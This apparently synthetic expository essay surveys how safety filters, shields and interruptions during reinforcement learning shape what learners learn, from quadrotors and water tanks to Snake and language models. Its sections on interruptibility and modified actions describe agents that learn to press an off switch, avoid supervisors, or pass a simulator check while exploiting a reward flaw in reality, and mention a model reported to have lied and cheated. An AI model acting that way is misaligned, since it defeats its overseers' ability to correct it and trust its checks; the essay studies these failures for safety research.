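# When safety interventions double as training levers for capability

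## What it means for a safety measure to shape learning

A safety intervention is any act that blocks, replaces, penalises or corrects what an AI system does in order to prevent harm. If the system is still learning, the same act can change what it learns, so developers can tune the intervention for performance as well as safety. For example, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained controllers to fly a small quadrotor in a figure of eight, within limits on its position, speed and tilt. They set the position limits 5% inside the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break them. They placed a safety filter between the controller and the rotors, a program that changes an unsafe command as little as needed to make it safe.

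Suppose the controller proposes a thrust that would carry the drone past its limits and into a crash. The filter simulates the drone's physics a fraction of a second ahead, finds that the thrust leaves no safe way out, and substitutes the closest command that leaves one. The drone turns in time. The learning algorithm then records the situation the drone was in, the command the controller proposed, the situation that followed, and a score. The last two result from the corrected command, so the record pairs a dangerous command with a safe outcome, and no crash enters the data. The correction has protected the drone, but it has also taught the controller something slightly false. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a learner trained this way "may grow dependent on the safety filter".

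### Policies, rewards and updates

The controller is an example of a policy, the rule a learner uses to choose its actions, which is usually a neural network. The score is a reward, a number that rates what happened. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates both with a thermostat that learns from scratch. It can turn a heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, turning the heater on in a cold room leads to more reward, so the policy comes to do that more often.

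Each step of that improvement is a training update, a small change to the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Reinforcement learning is the loop of observing, acting, collecting a reward and updating, repeated many thousands of times.

The drone's basic reward at each moment was exp(−2*d*²), where *d* is its distance in metres from where it should be. The reward is 1 when the drone is in the right place, about 0.61 at half a metre away and about 0.14 at a metre. This formula doesn't include safety, but the drone learns only from its records and rewards, so anything that alters either can alter the policy. The filter alters the records, and developers can also subtract reward whenever the filter has to act.

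A guard is any mechanism that carries out interventions. A filter is one kind, and a shield, which removes or replaces actions that violate a formal safety rule, is another. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) computed shields in advance from the rule and a simplified model of the learner's environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or overrides an unsafe choice, and it is meant to interfere only when safety requires it. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield can keep a drone out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but it cannot ensure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle.

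### What later training adds to a language model

A language model begins as a network trained to predict the next piece of text. This training gives it a great deal of knowledge but little tendency to answer questions. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, answered in two sentences.

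That later training, called post-training, usually has several stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then train it on people's preferences, and often finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes place in the preference stage. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. The language model is the policy, and a whole answer counts as one action. Safety was among the early popular uses of RLHF, and Lambert also credits preference training with a modest gain in ability, so the same stage has long served both safety and capability.

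Unlike the thermostat, which started with no skill, a language model enters post-training with a lot of it. Safety training can damage that skill or help bring it out.

Most language models that act on a user's behalf run inside a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, limits and feedback. *SIA* (2026) defines the harness as the fixed part of an agent outside the model's weights, including the standing instructions and the code that passes the model's requests to its tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026) also counts safety controls as part of the harness. A rule that stops a coding agent from deleting files without permission is therefore both a safeguard and part of the agent's working environment.

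### Three routes from an intervention to performance

A safety intervention can change performance through training, at run time, or through selection. These effects are easy to confuse because one intervention can have more than one of them.

In the training route, the intervention changes the weights. The drone's filter did this by supplying the outcomes that the policy learned from. The effect on training is more obvious with preference labels and refusal examples, because developers collect them for that purpose.

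A guard applied at run time changes what the system does without changing its weights. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) separates this from the training route by using one filter in both ways. In one version, the filter is added to a policy that was trained without regard for collisions. In the other, the filter is on during both training and flight. Only the second version gives the policy a chance to adapt to being corrected. *Self-Harness* (2026) is a clear run-time case for language models. The model proposes edits to its own scaffold, and the edits that pass testing stay, while the weights and the test remain fixed.

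Training can build run-time gains into the model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "harness distillation", in which developers train a model inside a specialised scaffold and then remove the scaffold. It reports that one such method kept over 80% of the behaviours that had depended on the scaffold. That figure doesn't show whether a safety limit would carry over as well as a skill does.

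In selection, a developer tests a finished model and decides whether to keep it. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's bar for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. People had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The decision itself changed which model customers could use without changing the model's weights. Customers lost, or at least had to wait for, a more capable model.

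Selecting among models can become a way of training them. A team that rejects a model usually wants to know why, and uses the answer when it plans the next one. If the team does this often enough, the test starts to influence training, though far less directly than a reward applied at every update.

### The safety tax

Researchers have mostly discussed the effect of safety work on performance as a cost. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* treats "alignment tax" and "safety tax" as two names for the same thing, and includes developers' time and extra computing in it. A narrower sense is more useful for following what training does: the safety tax is the loss of general ability caused by safety training. If *J* is a model's average score on ordinary tasks, then

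tax = *J*(before safety training) − *J*(after safety training).

A model's score on a mathematics test might fall from 80% to 76% after safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) introduced the term "safety tax" for this kind of loss in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

Definitions of the alignment tax differ on how to treat a rise in the model's score. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, set the tax to zero whenever the model does at least as well as before. That suits their aim of eliminating losses, but it gives a model that gained ten points the same tax as one that gained nothing. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* allows the number to fall below zero and calls the result a negative performance tax. This version is the one needed to tell whether a safety measure also raises performance. The same essay also suggests measuring a loss by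 the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its old score, the tax is 100%.

The tax measures only ability. A model can have a tax of zero and still have become more dangerous, so protection has to be measured separately.

### Three measures of protection

The most obvious measure is the safety of the guarded system, meaning the policy running with its guard on. For the drone, this is the number of times it breaks its limits while flying with its filter on.

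Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested the policy with the safety filter removed. In evaluation, there were no violations with the filter on, but every version of the policy committed violations without it. They didn't regard this as a failure, since they assumed that the filter would stay on. That may be reasonable for a drone whose maker controls the whole machine. The assumption is weaker where somebody else can copy the weights or switch the filter off, or where the filter's model of the world is incomplete.

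The last measure is whether the guard's verdict is still informative, meaning that danger is more common among the cases it flags than among cases in general. A verdict might be a filter intervening, a classifier flagging an answer, or a model passing a test before release. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that training a model to pass such a test is likely to make the verdict uninformative, because the model can learn to pass without becoming safe, while using the test only to reject bad models keeps it informative. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disputes such a sharp division and holds that some signals are worth training on, but it agrees that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure the result.

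These measures can move in different directions. In an invented example, a warehouse robot carries parcels past tall shelves and low pallets. Its safety filter brakes before any shelf, but its sensor misses the pallets. The developers first train the robot without the filter and add it afterwards. Later they change only one thing, leaving the filter on during training, with no penalty when it acts. In both cases they run 1,000 trips with the filter on, and then replay the same trips with it off.

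| Invented results per 1,000 trips | Filter added after training | Filter on during training |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the filter on | 5 | 1 |
| Collisions with the filter off | 50 | 400 |
| Trips on which the filter steps in | 60 | 980 |
| Of those, trips that end in a collision when replayed without it | 45 | 399 |

The guarded robot has become safer. Hitting a pallet still reduced its reward during training, so it learned to steer around pallets. The filter braked for shelves, which delayed the robot only for a moment, so it learned to drive at them at full speed. It probably delivers faster too. Without the filter, it crashes eight times as often as the old robot did.

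The filter's interventions are also now almost useless for identifying dangerous trips. Under the old arrangement, 5% of all trips were dangerous, compared with 75% of those on which the filter intervened, so an intervention was a good reason to look at the log. Now the figures are 40% and 41%. A developer who measured only collisions with the filter on would see an improvement and miss the other two changes.

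Different choices could have produced a different table. If the developers had subtracted reward each time the filter braked, the robot might have learned to slow down by itself, and the bare policy would have become safer along with the guarded system. If they had only fitted a better sensor to the finished robot, the bare policy would not have changed. Dual use can also help indirectly, because a safety measure that improves the product is more likely to be switched on. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that companies in a competitive market avoid safety techniques that make their products worse, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* contends that a large alignment tax looks increasingly unlikely.

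So a performance gain alone does not count for or against an intervention as protection. Using a safety intervention for training as well may weaken its protection, leave it intact or strengthen it, and the effect can differ from one measure to another. Much depends on whether the learner changes its behaviour in response to the intervention or carries on as if it were not there.

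## Whether a learner adapts to being overridden

One early line of work aims for a learner that does not adapt to being overridden. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside, which its owners care about more, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. These interruptions give the robot more reason to sort indoors than to go outside, although the person never meant to teach it that.

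Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, its policy still tends towards the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such a learner neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. This matters because a learner that loses reward whenever someone presses a stop button may learn to disable the button.

They model an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in the world around it. A rule *I* determines when to interrupt, a substitute policy π_INT picks the actions in the meantime, and θ is the probability that a requested interruption takes effect. The robot's behaviour is then

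θ*I* · π_INT + (1 − θ*I*) · π,

meaning that it follows the substitute policy with probability θ*I* and its own policy π otherwise.

The same paper gives a small example of how a learner can go wrong. In its starting state, the learner can receive a reward of 0.9 at every step forever, or receive 1 and move to another state. The second state also gives a reward of 1, unless an operator interrupts and forces an action that gives none. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward (the discount factor, γ, is 0.5). Without interruptions, moving on is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving on is worth less than 1.75. A learner that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in the starting state, where the operator never gets to interrupt it again.

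Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After every step, they move one entry towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action in the table, while Sarsa uses the one actually taken, so a poor action forced by an operator lowers the value of the action before it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. Their fix is to compute Sarsa's target using an action drawn from the learner's own policy, even when the operator imposed a different one.

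A learner finds out what an action is worth by trying it, so it can't learn about an action that a guard blocks every time. Orseau and Armstrong's proof therefore requires some interruptions to fail, with θ rising towards 1 during training. One schedule that meets their conditions is θ = 1 − 1/log *t*, where *t* counts the steps so far. After a million steps, about 7% of requested interruptions would not take effect. That may be fine in a simulator, but it is hard to accept when a real robot is at the edge of a cliff.

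### Separating the chosen action from the executed one

An operator's interruption is only one reason why a machine might do something other than what its policy chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover the others with a more general model. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, the probabilities P_S(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of moving to state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*, a reward function *R* and the discount factor γ. They add one element to get a modified-action Markov decision process:

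(*S*, *A*, P_S, P_A, *R*, γ).

The new element, P_A(*a* | π, *s*), is the action selection function. It gives the probability that action *a* is executed in state *s* when the learner's policy is π. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy. The executed actions follow the empirical policy, π̇(*a* | *s*) = P_A(*a* | π, *s*). Without a guard or a fault, the two policies are the same.

When a guard forbids certain actions, P_A sets their probability to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose a robot's virtual policy is to go forward 50% of the time, left 30% and right 20%. If the guard forbids going forward, the empirical policy is 60% left and 40% right.

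P_A depends on the whole policy, not just on the action chosen at that moment. The model can therefore describe a supervisor who runs the policy in a simulator or inspects the network's internals before letting it act. It also covers unwanted changes, such as a worn motor or errors from compressing a network to fit on a small chip.

### Four objectives that stop agreeing

In an ordinary Markov decision process, several ways of defining the learner's goal lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these definitions can lead to different best policies once P_A can change the action.

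**Reward maximisation** looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

π = arg max E[*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …].

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy, add up the reward each one earns and shift towards the variants that did well. Overrides affect the total reward, so the search adapts to them.

**Bellman optimality** defines the value of an action through the best action that could follow it:

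*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

The policy then picks the action with the highest *Q*. This is the objective of Q-learning. P_A doesn't appear in the equation, so the solution is the best policy for the world without the guard, even though all training took place with the guard on. Langlois and Everitt's result extends Orseau and Armstrong's from interruptions to any modification of actions.

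**Virtual policy value** replaces the best next action with one drawn from the learner's own policy:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)], with *a*′ drawn from π(*s*′).

If the policy also picks the highest-valued action in every state, the solution is again the best policy for the environment without overrides. The corresponding algorithm, Virtual Sarsa, uses the same fix that Orseau and Armstrong proposed.

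**Empirical policy value** uses the same equation but draws *a*′ from P_A(· | π, *s*′), the distribution of executed actions. Its algorithm, Empirical Sarsa, learns from the next action that was actually executed. The learner picks each action as if that action won't be overridden, but the values it compares include the effects of whatever a guard is likely to do later.

That combination can make the objective impossible to satisfy. Suppose action A is worth 2, action B is worth −2, and action C gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same choice, with γ = 0.9. A guard replaces C with B, but only if the policy is certain to choose C. As long as the policy is unsure between A and C, C is worth at least 2.8, so the learner should choose C every time. But once it does, the guard acts, the value of C falls to −0.8, and A is better again, so no policy is stable.

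### Two ways to avoid an override

A learner that adapts to overrides can reduce their effect by changing its surroundings or by changing how its policy looks to the guard. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, a learning algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favors policies that steer towards states where the guard constrains it less, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling the off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favors policies that avoid the override in the current state, for instance by choosing actions that don't trigger the constraint or by making the network look harmless to someone inspecting it.

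They derive these incentives from a causal diagram. A learner can gain from adapting to P_A only if P_A influences the reward along two paths, one through the choice of policy and one that bypasses it. If the paths can meet before the policy has changed any state of the world, the learner has a policy incentive. If they can meet at a state or later, it has a state incentive. Reward maximisation has both incentives, empirical policy value has only the state incentive, and Bellman optimality and virtual policy value have neither.

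Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small game. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulator and doing it in reality, but 10% of the time the game sends it to the other place. In either place it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for completing the task is 0 in the simulator and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in the simulator and 3 in reality. If the agent arrives in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulator. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3. Each algorithm settled on a single strategy across all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the game.

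| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulator | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulator | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| What the supervisor wanted | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

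The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well in the simulator and badly in reality. The policy passes the supervisor's check every time, so passing is no longer evidence of good behavior in reality. With Q-learning, the check catches every attempt at bad behavior. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

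Because of how the programs broke ties, Q-learning began training with the behaviour the supervisor wanted, but it then learned a different policy that received far less reward. A developer who compared the finished agents by reward alone would discard Q-learning and keep the evolution strategy.

### The off switch and the whisky

Two older test worlds show why no algorithm does best in every environment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of small worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time. In the off-switch world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route passes through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. Episodes last at most 100 steps. Pressing a button off the direct route disables the interruption and brings the highest expected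 reward, but the designers want the agent to leave the button alone.

In the whisky world, a gold coin is worth 50 and a flask of whisky on the way to it is worth 5. An agent that drinks the whisky makes most of its later moves at random and takes much longer to reach the coin. Here the designers want the agent to foresee this effect and walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly altered versions of both worlds. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky and pressed the button. (Virtual Sarsa was less steady than this suggests, and in the off-switch world some of its runs switched back and forth between strategies.)

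The results pair up this way because the model represents both an operator's interruption and a drunken stagger as P_A replacing the chosen action. Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent will walk straight to the gold, so the whisky appears to add five points with no downside. It likewise values the corridor as if the agent won't be interrupted there, so the agent doesn't learn to press the button.

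Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, and it still ignores overrides. The difference between these algorithms depends on which next action the learning target assumes.

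Whether a learner adapts also depends on whether the record holds the action it proposed or the one that was executed. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network, was indifferent to the off switch, but only after they changed their code so that Rainbow learned from the executed action after an interruption. If the record holds the proposed action, the learner treats the override as part of how its environment works. Moving forward in the corridor then appears to fail often, so even an algorithm that would otherwise ignore overrides will learn to avoid the corridor.

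Developers can use this choice deliberately. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if its records contained the proposed actions, and an agent could then get both worlds right if someone decides in advance which modifications count as part of the world. This works only when the override depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it fails when a supervisor tests the policy somewhere else, as in the simulator game. The drone in the previous section also learned from records of proposed commands.

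### Teaching the learner without teaching it to resist

Q-learning ignores interventions and learns only from the rewards of the actions that were carried out. If a supervisor keeps pulling a self-driving car back from the edge of the road, the car will learn to stay on the road without the supervisor only if leaving it lowers its reward and the learner has experienced some of that loss. In the simulator game, the supervisor repeatedly aborted the Q-learning agent's attempts to exploit the flaw, but the agent was still trying at the end of training and would have succeeded on its first day without a supervisor.

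A learner that does respond to interventions can learn any behavior that makes them rarer or reduces the reward it loses to them. Driving more carefully and disabling the switch both do this. Nothing in the reward distinguishes the two, so the outcome depends on which is easier to find and yields more reward.

Subtracting reward when the guard acts doesn't solve this. If the training record stores the executed action, the penalty applies to the guard's safe substitute and makes the safe action look worse to the learner. If it stores the proposed action, the penalty applies to the action the developer wants to discourage, but it gives the learner a reason to avoid the guard as well as the danger.

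*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to build shutdown and override mechanisms that run outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. This is a practical way to put the mechanisms out of the agent's reach, like removing the button in the off-switch world. It should remove much of the opportunity for an adversarial state incentive to cause harm. It does little about the policy incentive, because an agent that behaves well only during inspections doesn't need to tamper with the mechanisms.

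### How far the results reach

The theorems of Langlois and Everitt describe where learning ends up, not how long it takes or what happens on the way. They apply to algorithms that keep a separate table entry for every state and action, and they require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. A guard can make that impossible, even if the learner explores by adding random actions, as is usual, because the guard can override those too. The experiments ran for millions of steps in worlds with very few states.

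Rainbow's indifference to the off switch is some evidence that the theory carries over to neural networks, but a routine setting can remove that indifference. Many versions of Q-learning speed up learning by adding up the rewards from several real steps before estimating the rest. Leike and colleagues turned this feature off because, with three real steps in the target, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The extra steps had let the overrides affect the target. An engineer trying only to speed up training could therefore make a learner sensitive to being overridden.

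The theory also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant. Real agents often have to rely on memory, and an override can disturb it. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones that navigate with incomplete information and keep a running summary of what they have seen. During an override, the summary keeps updating on the results of manoeuvres the policy didn't choose. They compared flights with and without an override from identical starting conditions, and found that the overridden flights had a higher risk of collision after the policy got control back.

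To fix this, they gave the policy the action it had last proposed and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced it, and redesigned its memory to use both. The best design cut collisions after an override by 74% compared with the standard policy, with no loss of performance on flights without an override. Orseau and Armstrong wanted interruptions to have no effect on what an agent learns. Some effect is unavoidable for an agent with a memory, and it seems safer to tell the policy when an override has happened than to let it misinterpret the result.

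### Policy gradients and language models

The biggest gap concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of picking the best entry from a table of values. They include proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice for RLHF. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. In the off-switch world, Leike and colleagues found that A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button.

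Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, in an appendix. The agent chooses among three levers with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override reverses its preferences, so the levers it favours most are the least likely to be pulled. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best lever and got an average reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst lever and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better levers and averaged −0.54, which is worse than choosing at random. Langlois and Everitt note that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, and leave a precise explanation to future work.

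A likely reason is that REINFORCE makes rewarded actions more probable on the assumption that its own policy produced them, and an override breaks that assumption. Conrad and colleagues address the same problem in PPO, which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to predict future reward. PPO reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. In their version, an overridden step gives the actor no direct credit or blame, but the critic still learns from it.

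The effect may be close to empirical policy value. The actor learns nothing directly from a step on which it is overridden, but the critic's predictions include the consequences of overrides, and those predictions affect the credit for earlier actions. The actor could therefore still have an incentive to avoid places where overrides happen. Conrad and colleagues couldn't have detected this incentive in their experiments, because they scheduled the training overrides at random and the drone had no way to avoid them.

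*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) examines a different weakness in actor-critic methods like this one when they are used with safety filters like the drone's. If a filter turns commands of 8, 9 and 10 all into 5, the learner gets the same result each time and can't tell that 8 was closer to being acceptable. The paper finds that this loss of information does more damage when developers build the filter into the policy than when they treat it as part of the environment. It studies how well the learner learns and leaves open whether the learner comes to avoid the filter.

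The closest work on language models is Nath and Krishnaswamy's *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025). They apply the modified-action model to conversations in which one language model works on a puzzle and another makes suggestions, some misleading. They argue that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, produces a policy that satisfies a version of Bellman optimality. That policy should therefore be optimal in a world without interventions and generally fall short in one with them. Their alternative penalises the language model for changing its answer when the prompt includes a statement that the partner's suggestion won't help. On a puzzle about the weights of blocks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 14.06, against 9.56 for the next best method.

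Suggestions are much weaker than overrides, though, because the model can reject a suggestion, whereas a guard replaces the action regardless. Nath and Krishnaswamy also prove Bellman optimality only for preference methods and assume it for PPO. There seems to be no result yet showing which of the four objectives applies when a language model is trained by policy gradient under forced overrides. If a permission rule blocks a coding agent's commands during PPO training, we can't yet tell from theory whether the agent will ignore the rule, learn from it or look for a way round it. A2C's behaviour in the off-switch world is slight evidence that the agent would adapt, and a reason to test for workarounds instead of assuming it will ignore the rule.

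## Blocking unsafe actions during training

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank to show how a shield works during training. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve, which lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open, while up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. Within those rules, the learner tries to keep the heater's energy use low, though nobody knows exactly how it depends on the water level.

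To build the shield, a program treats the problem as a game in which one player sets the valve and the other chooses the flows. The program finds every situation from which the first player can obey the rules forever, whatever the second player does. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such situation. For example, it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of full inflow and no outflow would bring the tank to its limit. The calculation does not include energy, which the learner still has to work out by trial and error.

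### Two places to put a shield

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the only action on the list is to keep the valve closed. A post-posed shield checks the learner's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

Post-posed shielding works with almost any learner, including one that has finished training, while preemptive shielding needs a learning algorithm that can accept a changing list of actions. In another version of post-posed shielding, the learner ranks several actions and the shield selects the first safe one. This lets the learner update its estimates for several actions in one step.

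The choice of shield also affects what developers can learn about the policy. A post-posed shield's log contains every unsafe action the policy proposed. A preemptive shield prevents the policy from proposing any, so its log contains none even if the policy would have acted unsafely without the shield. Developers can recover some of this information by recording the probability the policy gave each action before the shield removed it.

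### What the learner records

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the policy proposes opening the valve, and a post-posed shield keeps it closed. A second later the tank holds 94.5 litres, and the reward is −2 because of the energy used. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four ways to store such an event. The table applies them to this invented case, with a penalty of 10 for a blocked action.

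| Record | Stored action and reward | What it implies about opening the valve at 95 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Open, −2 | As good as keeping it closed |
| Proposed action with penalty | Open, −12 | Worse than keeping it closed |
| Executed action | Keep closed, −2 | Nothing |
| Both | Open, −12, and keep closed, −2 | Worse than keeping it closed |

The first record is accurate while the shield stays on, because proposing to open the valve has the same result as leaving it closed, but it becomes dangerously wrong if someone removes the shield. The executed action accurately records what happened in the tank, but it provides no evidence about opening the valve at that level. A neural network will still produce an estimate for that action, probably by extrapolating from lower levels, where opening the valve was fine.

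Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say the shield has to stay on after training, whether developers give the blocked action the real reward or a punishment. Even with a punishment, they see no guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions.

With a preemptive shield, the proposed action and the executed action are the same, so developers don't have to choose between them. But the blocked actions never enter the records. Q-learning also needs to restrict its search for the highest-valued next action to permitted actions. Otherwise, an overestimated value for an action the learner has never tried can spread to the values of earlier states.

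Sources disagree about which record is best for performance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the critic should learn from the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Recording the proposed action with a penalty led to the fewest interventions and the highest reward, which was above the average for learners without a guard. Storing the executed action helped when the guard substituted the closest safe action but hurt when it substituted a random safe one. But in one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, the only learner to find the best path had a shield that accepted three ranked actions and gave no penalties.

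### Faster learning with the shield on

Blocking unsafe actions often speeds up learning, because the learner wastes less time on failures. In the water tank task, Q-learning and Sarsa both reached an optimal policy without a shield, but reached it much sooner with one. A simulated car learning to drive around a block also improved faster with a shield and never crashed, while a car without one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced its safety rules without changing the learner's score.

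Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, report similar gains in two small grid worlds built on MiniGrid, a library of test environments. They used PPO with a preemptive shield and averaged five runs for each setting. In the first world, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava. The shield blocks any move whose risk of ending in lava exceeds a threshold, set at 1% or 0.1%. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

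The second world contains a patrolling adversary. The agent again earns 1 at the goal, loses 1 if the adversary catches it, and loses 0.01 for every step. Here the shield permitted no risk, even if the adversary played optimally. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low.

Pranger and Könighofer explain that the shield frees the agent to learn its task instead of how to avoid the adversary. This explains the faster learning, but it is also a reason to doubt how well the policy would do without the shield. The shield's model already describes where the lava is and how the adversary can move, so the policy has little need to learn either. They measured training with the shield on and did not test the finished policies without it.

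### Removing the shield in Snake

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) ran that test in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off its opponent, and the game is a tie if their heads collide. The learner controls one snake, and an already trained agent controls the other.

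The snake makes a decision only at crossings. While the snake travels down a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each choice at the next crossing. The risk is the probability of a collision within the next 15 steps, given a statistical model of the opponent and assuming the learner's snake plays as safely as possible from then on. The shield blocks the choices that are too risky.

There are two ways to define "too risky". A relative threshold, δ, compares each choice with the safest one available:

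permit a choice if δ × its risk ≤ the lowest available risk.

If the safest corridor has a 2% risk and δ is 0.5, the shield permits corridors with a risk of up to 4%. An absolute threshold, λ, permits any choice whose risk is at most λ, or only the safest choice if none qualifies. The shield is strict at λ = 0.01, but at λ = 0.5 it blocks a corridor only if a collision is more likely than not even with the safest possible play afterwards.

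In the first experiment, a simple Q-learning agent won 96 of 100 games after training and playing with the shield, and 54 after training without it. This comparison can't show what the policy learned about safety, because the shield stayed on during the games. The agent's only input was its distance from the next apple, so it couldn't learn to avoid the other snake.

The later experiments used deep Q-learning, with a neural network that took in the positions of the snakes and apples. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents in four ways, for 270,000 steps each: without a shield, with an ordinary shield at λ = 0.01, and with an "informed" shield at λ = 0.01 or λ = 0.5. Whenever the snake reaches a crossing with blocked actions, an informed shield gives the learner a reward of −100 for each of them, including those it wouldn't have picked, so the learner gets a warning about every dangerous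 action without having to take it.

The cautious Agent 2 received a reward of 30 for eating an apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, and lost 100 for a defeat or a tie. It received nothing for cutting off its opponent. During training, every shielded version earned more reward than the unshielded one. The strict informed shield did slightly worse than the permissive one because it kept the snake away from apples that carried even a small risk, which gave the opponent time to eat its own apples.

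Every 10,000 steps, Könighofer and colleagues paused training and had each policy play 1,000 games without a shield. In these games the order reversed, and the policy trained without a shield earned clearly more reward and had fewer collisions than any of the others. The policy trained with the strict informed shield had substantially fewer collisions than the one trained with the ordinary shield, but the policy trained with the permissive informed shield did not.

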